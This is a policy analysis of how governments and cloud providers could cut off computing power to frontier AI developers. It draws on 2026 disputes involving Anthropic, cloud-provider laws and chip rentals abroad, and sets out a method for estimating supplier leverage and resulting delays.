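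A government can also reduce a developer's computing power by scaring off its customers. After the February announcements, more than a hundred businesses told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that the full set of restrictions could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. A $3 billion loss would equal about 30% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter.

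### The export order of June 2026

The second dispute began on 12 June, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to them, including its foreign employees in the United States. Another US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and use the models to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

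Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it allowed approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the licence requirement, it dropped it for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

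The order was addressed only to Anthropic, which could go on training other models. No cloud provider refused service or was required to, but the order still took two of the most advanced models in the world off the market. A government that wants to stop a domestic developer may therefore find it easier to order the developer directly. It would need cloud providers mainly if the developer disobeyed or was abroad.

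The threat of an order may be enough for some purposes. OpenAI agreed that month to let the administration screen users of OpenAI's own new model, according to *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026).

The legal basis for the June order was weak. One of the rules Commerce cited covers military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown also points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software over the cloud isn't an export unless technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a person who sends Fable a prompt gets an answer but never sees the model's parameters. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the order a week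 later, so courts may never rule on its legal theory.

Commerce moved quickly because few people had to agree. S&P Global (2026) reports that the official in charge of export controls told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to. If Commerce can treat remote access as an export, it might also claim that renting chips to a foreign customer is an export. That could cover a Chinese developer, but it wouldn't obviously cover OpenAI or Anthropic, which are American companies that mostly use chips in the United States.

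### Laws that apply to cloud providers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, much as banks do. Providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers run the same checks, and to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce could have restricted or banned accounts for particular foreign customers or countries, which would have let it order providers to refuse them together. But the proposal covered only foreign customers, and it appears never to have become a final rule. In January 2025 Trump revoked one of the two presidential orders behind it, Biden's 2023 order on AI.

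The Remote Access Security Act, a bill still pending in Congress at the end of June 2026, would let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips and other items already covered by its export rules. Mayer Brown reads the bill as evidence that Commerce doesn't have this power yet, since Congress would otherwise have little need to grant it.

US Treasury sanctions on Russia already cover certain "cloud-based services," according to the Harvard Law Review essay. A sanctioned developer could lose every American provider at once. But the statute behind these sanctions requires a foreign interest of some kind, and it protects "informational materials." The government would have great difficulty using it against an American company in a dispute over safety or contract terms.

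| Tool | Whom it binds | Could it stop an American developer renting chips? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 designation | The Pentagon and contractors working on its security systems | No | A California court ruled Anthropic's designation unlawful |
| Designation under the 2018 act | The Pentagon and contractors on its work | No | Upheld on appeal, rehearing requested |
| Export licence for a model | The developer | No, but it can stop the developer offering the model | Lifted on 30 June |
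| Remote Access Security Act | Providers with foreign customers | Probably not | Still a bill in June |
| Customer identification rules | Providers with foreign customers | No | Proposed in 2024, apparently never final |
| Sanctions | American people and companies | Only with a foreign connection | In force against Russia and others |

California came closest to requiring providers to be able to stop a training run. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made operators of large computing clusters identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a frontier model. Operators would also have had to be able to promptly shut down everything such a customer was running. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. SB 53, which he signed a year later, puts its safety duties on developers and leaves out the duties on cluster operators. New York's RAISE Act, from December 2025, also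 regulates developers.

The European Union's AI Act likewise puts its duties for large models on the companies that develop them. The European Commission can restrict such a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market, but the act doesn't make cloud providers check on customers who train one. The EU's Data Act affects cloud providers most directly. It has applied since September 2025 and makes them help customers leave. Providers can require at most two months' notice before a customer starts switching, and from January 2027 they can no longer charge for the switch. These rules make it slightly easier for a developer to replace a provider that refuses to serve it.

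### Chinese developers renting chips abroad

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese developers can still rent these chips in other countries. In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal described engineers from a Chinese company who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. The company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there, and the engineers used the data on the drives to train a model. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centres in Southeast Asia.

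Much of this renting is legal. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned providers that they might need a licence if they knew that a Chinese customer would train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but it didn't forbid ordinary commercial rental. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited how many advanced chips many countries could import, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May. The rentals are therefore stronger evidence that the government hasn't closed the gap than that it couldn't.

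A ban would still be difficult to enforce on foreign providers. An American provider would probably obey a ban on serving Chinese developers, because the government could fine it or prosecute its managers. A Malaysian provider might ignore the ban, or rent to a Singaporean company without asking who was behind it. The United States has some power over foreign providers because they want more Nvidia chips, and it could refuse export licences to any that served a banned customer, but the chips already in Malaysia would keep working.

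OpenAI or Anthropic would find it much harder to evade a ban this way. If the 300 servers held eight chips each, which is usual, the Chinese company rented about 2,400 chips. Anthropic used the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, nearly 500 times as many even if every chip the company rented in Malaysia was an H100. Every large provider would know who was behind an order for half a million chips, though a provider might not notice who was really behind an order for 2,400.

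### Which countries could give such an order

For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted the places where customers could rent AI chips in October 2023 from six large clouds: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. Cloud companies group their data centres into "regions", each usually named after a nearby city. The researchers checked the companies' websites and customer interfaces to find which Nvidia GPUs each region offered. The A100 and H100 were the most powerful models at the time.

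| Country or group | Regions with GPUs | Regions with A100s | Regions with H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 27 | 9 | 0 |
| United States | 22 | 18 | 8 |
| EU members | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Singapore | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Japan | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All others | 32 | 6 | 0 |
| World | 101 | 48 | 9 |

The EU row is the sum of the entries for individual countries, which differs slightly from the paper's own EU total of 11. Only 30 countries had any region with GPUs, so most governments had no such data centre to regulate. The only region with H100s outside the United States was in the Netherlands.

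The census is a rough guide to who could act today. H100s were new in 2023, and large sites have since opened or begun construction in many places, including Norway and the Gulf. The census also counts a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with tens of thousands, and leaves out Google's TPUs, the neoclouds and developers' private data centres. Experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues thought American regions generally had more chips of any given type than other regions, so the census probably understates the American lead.

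A government can give orders to data centres on its territory and also to companies based there. The Dutch government can give orders to any data centre in the Netherlands, whoever owns it. If the US government gives an order to Microsoft, Microsoft has to apply it in its Dutch data centre too, unless Dutch or EU law forbids it. The United States therefore has two ways to reach most of the computing power that frontier developers use, and no other country can reach nearly as much. China could make Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent refuse a Chinese developer, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't depend on them. A European country could take away some of the capacity an American developer uses to serve people nearby, but probably couldn't stop it from training.

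### What an order couldn't do

A court might overturn an order that had no clear basis in law, but the developer could lose weeks of computing power first. Lin suspended Hegseth's ban 17 days after Anthropic sued. If Amazon and Google had obeyed the ban from the first day, Anthropic would have been without most of its chips for nearly four weeks. Courts may also be reluctant to step in when the government cites national security. In April, when the United States was at war with Iran, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company." Judges might weigh the loss of all Anthropic's computing power differently, because it would harm the company far more than losing military sales.

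Congress could give the government a clear legal basis for making cloud providers refuse together. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* compares Hegseth's ban to a 2018 law that bars federal contractors from using certain Huawei telecoms equipment, even in work unrelated to the government. Congress explicitly authorized that restriction, but Hegseth had no such authorization for his ban. A similar law could bar federal contractors from renting chips to a named developer. It would bind nearly every large provider, because nearly all of them sell to the government, though the developer would certainly challenge it in court.

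Even a lawful order to every cloud provider would miss Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which run on their own companies' chips. The government would have to order those companies directly to stop training. If the order covered only cloud services, Anthropic could also keep using the chips it leases under Anthropic Direct. A law that covered anyone operating a large cluster would close both gaps, as long as it also applied to operators with no outside customers.

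The government might also not want to use such a power. While it was defending its designation of Anthropic in court, it was discussing how federal agencies could use the company's earlier Mythos model. The press reported in April that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. Hegseth's announcement required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Cutting off the company's computing power would have put at risk a service the military was still using.

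## How to count cloud capacity in an assessment of leverage

A leverage assessment estimates how much one actor could influence another by supplying or withholding something. Forecasters use it to judge how likely someone is to stop or slow a developer. Regulators use it to decide which companies should have legal duties, and campaigners use it to decide whom to pressure. Investors usually ask instead how much a supplier would lose if a large customer left.

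### How published assessments treat cloud providers

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration at each stage of the AI supply chain with the Herfindahl index, calculated from percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and anything above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated. Cloud platforms score 1,410, about the same as a market split equally among seven companies. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, advanced chip packaging 8,100 and the most advanced lithography 10,000. Someone relying on this measure would ignore cloud platforms and look for leverage in the chip supply chain.

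Akimitsu also argues that a chokepoint does its damage by cutting off an input, because a higher price barely matters when the input is a small part of the final cost. If packaging makes up 5% of a chip's cost and its price doubles, the chip costs 5% more, but without packaging the chip can't be made. This argument doesn't apply to cloud computing, where a provider can hurt a developer by raising prices as well as by refusing service. Computing cost Anthropic 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so a 10% rise in that cost would have taken almost 6 cents more of every dollar.

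For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) had a language model read more than 13,000 public documents and record who supplies, funds or works with whom. The resulting network covers about 9,700 organisations, and in it Google has 426 supply relationships, Microsoft 331 and Amazon 198. But when they ranked organisations by how far upstream they sit, Crusoe, GMI Cloud and IREN came just below the chip companies TSMC and Groq, while Amazon, which runs a gigawatt campus for Anthropic, missed the top six. Cen and colleagues note that their figures measure the number of relationships, not market strength, so a pilot project can count as much as a gigawatt of capacity. The map is good for finding suppliers an analyst might have missed, but it can't show which of them could block a developer.

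The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026) scores a country's dependence on a technology from 1 to 5 on each of 12 indicators. It separately assesses whether substitutes exist, how long replacement would take and what switching would cost, which many assessments combine. It rates Britain's reliance on hyperscale cloud as "managed dependence", meaning that losing access would be very serious but the government can do little beyond reducing lock-in and protecting its most sensitive uses. The paper also considers the supplier's side, concluding that ASML would probably collapse if it cut off one of its few key markets. Oracle is in a similar but less extreme position with OpenAI.

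On their scale, a frontier developer that lost half its computing power would score 3 or 4 out of 5 for replacement time, since 3 means 6 to 12 months and 4 means one to three years. But the scores don't depend on how much capacity each supplier provides, so they can't show whether two providers together could block a developer that neither could block alone.

Campaigners who want to halt AI development mostly ignore cloud providers. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, focuses on TSMC, ASML and the large data centres that governments could find and inspect. *Systematically Dismantle the AI Compute Supply Chain* has similar targets. This makes sense for their goal, because Google could continue developing its own models almost unaffected even if every cloud provider refused to serve AI developers. *How should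 you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* has a narrower aim and proposes capping the computing power that developers use for research. It doesn't target cloud providers either, because the cap would apply directly to developers.

Other campaigners look for leverage in local politics. According to the Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026), local opposition helped to block or stall 48 data-centre projects worth $156 billion in 2025. Such opposition limits future capacity but doesn't switch off chips already in use. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* treats the big cloud companies as gatekeepers because large-scale AI development depends on computing power they control. But it is mainly about their market power, and a provider can have a lot of market power without being able to stop anyone from developing AI.

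Some of the disagreement is about timing. *The Closing Window* (2026), which assesses whether governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, finds that tracking new chip production is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold. Someone planning for 2030 might therefore concentrate on chip factories, but someone asking what could happen next month has to consider data centre operators, because a factory can't switch off chips it has already shipped.

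Investors see some of the same dependence in company accounts. In its annual report, Nvidia mentions an AI company that contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting cloud capacity from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this company is very likely OpenAI. An investor would read that as a risk to Nvidia, but it is also evidence about leverage over OpenAI, because Nvidia could lose revenue if the clouds turned OpenAI away.

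### A method in six steps

None of these assessments starts from one developer's actual suppliers. The following method does.

1. Name the developer, the actor, the action and the time horizon. "Microsoft has leverage over OpenAI" is too vague to test. "If Microsoft ended all service in March, OpenAI couldn't train a new frontier model that year" is specific enough.
2. List the developer's running capacity by supplier, in H100-equivalents if possible. Electrical power is the next best measure, then current spending.
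3. Set the least capacity the developer needs for the activity in question.
4. Remove each supplier in turn, then each combination of suppliers, and check whether enough capacity remains.
5. Estimate how long each refusal would set the developer back.
6. Weight each delay by the probability of the refusal.

The third step takes the most judgement. Serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, so Anthropic might be able to stay in business on 35% of its capacity but need 70% or more to keep its research near the frontier. Nobody outside the company knows the real thresholds, and the company may not know them either, so it is best to try several estimates.

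The same chips can have more than one supplier. If Microsoft rents chips from CoreWeave and then rents them to OpenAI, either Microsoft or CoreWeave can cut off OpenAI's access to them. Those chips belong in both companies' totals when the analyst assesses each company's leverage separately, but they count only once when the analyst assesses the two companies' combined leverage.

### Testing for a veto

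Electricity regulators already use a test like the one in the fourth step. In *Horizontal Market Power*, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) calls a seller pivotal if the market can't meet peak demand without some supply from that seller or its affiliates. PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, applies a joint version of the test, finding market power where three suppliers acting together could leave demand unmet, according to the Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Upholds PJM Supplier Test Decision but Requests Modifications* (2009). Computing power is similar to electricity in that a training run needs a certain amount of it at the same time, so chips that arrive next year can't make up for a shortage now.

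Suppose a developer gets 35% of its capacity from supplier A, 30% from B, 20% from C and 15% from D. A refusal to supply blocks the developer if the remaining capacity is less than the developer needs.

| Who refuses | Capacity left | Blocked if it needs 60%? | Blocked if it needs 70%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | No | Yes |
| B | 70% | No | No |
| C | 80% | No | No |
| D | 85% | No | No |
| A and B | 35% | Yes | Yes |
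| A and C | 45% | Yes | Yes |
| A and D | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| B and C | 50% | Yes | Yes |
| B and D | 55% | Yes | Yes |
| C and D | 65% | No | Yes |

If the developer needs 60% of its capacity, no supplier can block it alone, but five of the six pairs can. If it needs 70%, supplier A can block it alone, and any pair can block it together.

The Herfindahl index doesn't reflect this difference. Morris and colleagues (2023), writing about electricity regulation, calculate an index of 3,000 for four sellers with 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a market. The same calculation gives 2,750 for A to D, regardless of how much capacity the developer needs.

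The table assumes that the developer can't find any replacement within the time horizon. If it needed 60% of its original capacity and could quickly get another 10% elsewhere, only two pairs could still block it, A with B and A with C. An analyst therefore has to estimate how much spare capacity the developer could reach in time. FERC's test uses capacity that sellers haven't committed elsewhere, and the same rule makes sense for chips.

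A supplier that can't block a developer may still have leverage over it. California's grid operator warns in a report on three-supplier tests that generators can sometimes raise prices even when they aren't fully pivotal (CAISO 2013). In the example, B can't block a developer that needs 70%, but if B refused, exactly 70% would remain, with no margin for a broken transformer or a late delivery. The developer would probably pay B a lot to avoid that.

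### Estimating the delay

The formula for how long a developer takes to regain its old capacity also gives the setback from a refusal. If the developer permanently loses a share *s* of its capacity and the rest keeps growing by the planned factor of *g* a year, then:

delay in years = ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln(g)

The developer stays this far behind its plan afterwards, unless it manages to grow faster than it had intended.

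Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Its electrical capacity only tripled, but newer chips do more computing per watt. With *g* = 4, losing 40% of capacity causes a delay of about 4.4 months, and losing 90% causes a delay of about 20 months. The delay grows faster than the loss because each additional percentage point lost is a larger share of the remaining capacity.

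The estimated recovery time depends heavily on the assumption that growth continues from other sources. The next table shows how long the developer would take to regain its old capacity if that growth slowed.

| Yearly growth of the remaining capacity | After losing 40% | After losing 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 4.4 months | 20 months |
| Twofold | 8.8 months | 40 months |
| 1.5-fold | 15 months | 68 months |
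| None | Never | Never |

If capacity keeps growing more slowly than planned, the developer also falls further behind. A developer that planned to quadruple its capacity every year, but lost 40% of it and then only doubled it every year, would have 2.4 times its original capacity after two years instead of the planned 16 times. Under the plan, it would have reached 2.4 times in less than eight months, so it would be about 16 months behind.

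If the other suppliers stopped delivering for six months and then returned to the planned rate, the delay would be six months longer. If the provider restored service after a month, perhaps because a court ordered it to, the developer would lose roughly a month at most, plus any customers who had left. The formula doesn't work for a developer that loses all its capacity, because nothing remains to grow. In that case, the analyst has to estimate how soon the developer could get any new capacity.

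A developer's progress may slow by less than the share of computing power it loses. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer whose research speeds up with the square root of its research computing, so four times the computing doubles the speed. On that assumption, losing 40% of its research computing would slow the developer's research by about 23%, and losing 90% would slow it by about 68%. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how much computing researchers had needed to develop a set of known techniques. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of those techniques.

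Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give computing a larger role. They study the "time horizon" of AI models, meaning the length of the software tasks that models can complete at a given rate of success. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. They derive that its exponential growth rate is proportional to that of computing. If computing grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, both rates would halve, and the time horizon would take about 14 months to double. Using OpenAI's own spending forecasts, which slow down after about 2028, they project that AI will succeed at half of month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the old trend implies.

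Their model assumes that research is limited by computing power and not by the number of researchers, human or AI. The evidence for this assumption comes from only two families of models, so it is suggestive at best. The assumption is compatible with the finding about eight H100s, since a developer can discover a method on a few chips and still need hundreds of thousands to train a frontier model with it. The delay in what a developer's models can do is therefore much less certain than the delay in its computing power, which is fairly easy to estimate.

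### Weighting by probability

Suppose each of the four invented suppliers has a 5% chance of refusing within a year, independently of the others. If the developer needs 60% of its capacity, the chance that refusals block it is about 1.2%. If it needs 70%, A's refusal alone is enough to block it, and the chance rises to about 5.7%.

The expected delay can be calculated similarly. Losing A would cause a delay of 3.7 months at fourfold growth, so a 5% chance of losing it amounts to an expected delay of about six days. Expected values are useful for comparing options. For example, a campaign that doubled A's chance of refusing would add another six days, and the campaigners could ask whether the same effort would achieve more elsewhere. But the actual delay would be either zero or nearly four months, so a developer planning for the worst should use the longer figure.

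### Common errors

Scarcity does not by itself give a provider a veto. In the invented example, C could not block any developer alone, even if it were fully booked for two years. Scarcity matters because it reduces the spare capacity that the developer can reach. When that falls from 10% to nothing, the number of pairs of providers that can block a developer needing 60% rises from two to five.

Analysts can also count the same upstream limit twice. Suppose an estimate adds six months for a shortage of chips at TSMC and another six for a shortage of cloud capacity. If cloud providers are short of capacity because they are waiting for those chips, the total delay is six months, not twelve. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) warns against the reverse mistake of counting two chip designers as separate safeguards when both depend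 on the same foundry or memory supplier. Analysts can avoid both mistakes by tracing each shortage to its cause and counting each cause once.

Treating providers as independent is a mistake when one government can bind them all. In the invented example, a 3% chance of an order covering all four suppliers would raise the chance of a block from 1.2% to about 4.1%. Most of that risk would come from the order, so adding a fifth supplier under the same government would lower it very little.

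Analysts who rely on announcements may also mistake contracted capacity for running capacity. Sora (2026), in *Your AI vendor is becoming your landlord*, reports that Anthropic's April agreement with Amazon secures up to 5 gigawatts, but Amazon's largest site for Anthropic had only about one gigawatt in November. Suppose a developer runs 2 gigawatts, half of them from provider A, and has signed with provider B for another 5 gigawatts by 2029. Provider A accounts for only a seventh of the running and contracted capacity combined, but it could cut off half of what the developer is running now.

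### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic is an example of a developer that rents capacity. If SpaceXAI ended both of its contracts with Anthropic as early as it could, the last of that capacity would be gone by the end of May 2027. The horizon here is the end of 2027. SpaceXAI received about half of Anthropic's computing spending in the third quarter of 2026 but probably supplied a smaller share of its chips, so 40% is a reasonable guess for that share.

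Anthropic would have 60% left. If it needs 35% to serve its customers, SpaceXAI couldn't put it out of business. If it needs 70% to keep its research near the frontier, SpaceXAI could block that, at least for a while.

The length of the block depends on how fast Anthropic's other suppliers deliver. Fourfold growth is probably too optimistic, since much of Anthropic's growth in 2026 came from SpaceXAI itself. If the other capacity doubled every year, Anthropic would be back above 70% of its old level in less than three months, around late August, and would regain all of it after about nine months, in early 2028. But its rivals would also have grown by August, so 70% of the old level might no longer be enough. If SpaceXAI had a 20% chance of blocking Anthropic, another invented figure, the expected delay would be a little under two months.

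An order from the US government to every American provider needs a separate calculation. It would remove almost all the computing capacity Anthropic rents, which would block Anthropic for as long as the order lasted, however much capacity it plausibly needs. If there were a 1% chance of an order lasting a year, the expected delay would be about four days. On these numbers, the expected delay from SpaceXAI would be longer, but a government order would do far more damage if it happened.

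A refusal by outside cloud providers would not delay Google DeepMind, because they supply none of the capacity it depends on. Meta is between the two cases. If it rented 20% of its capacity and all its providers refused at once, it would keep 80% and be set back by about two months, assuming fourfold annual growth.

The result for DeepMind changes if the actor is TSMC. If TSMC made no AI chips for a year, DeepMind could keep using its existing chips and Google could install those it had already received, but DeepMind's capacity would then stop growing and it would fall up to a year behind its plan. The same would happen to Anthropic and nearly every other frontier developer. A halt at TSMC would therefore slow them all without necessarily changing who was in front, whereas a cloud provider's refusal would hold back one developer while its rivals moved ahead.
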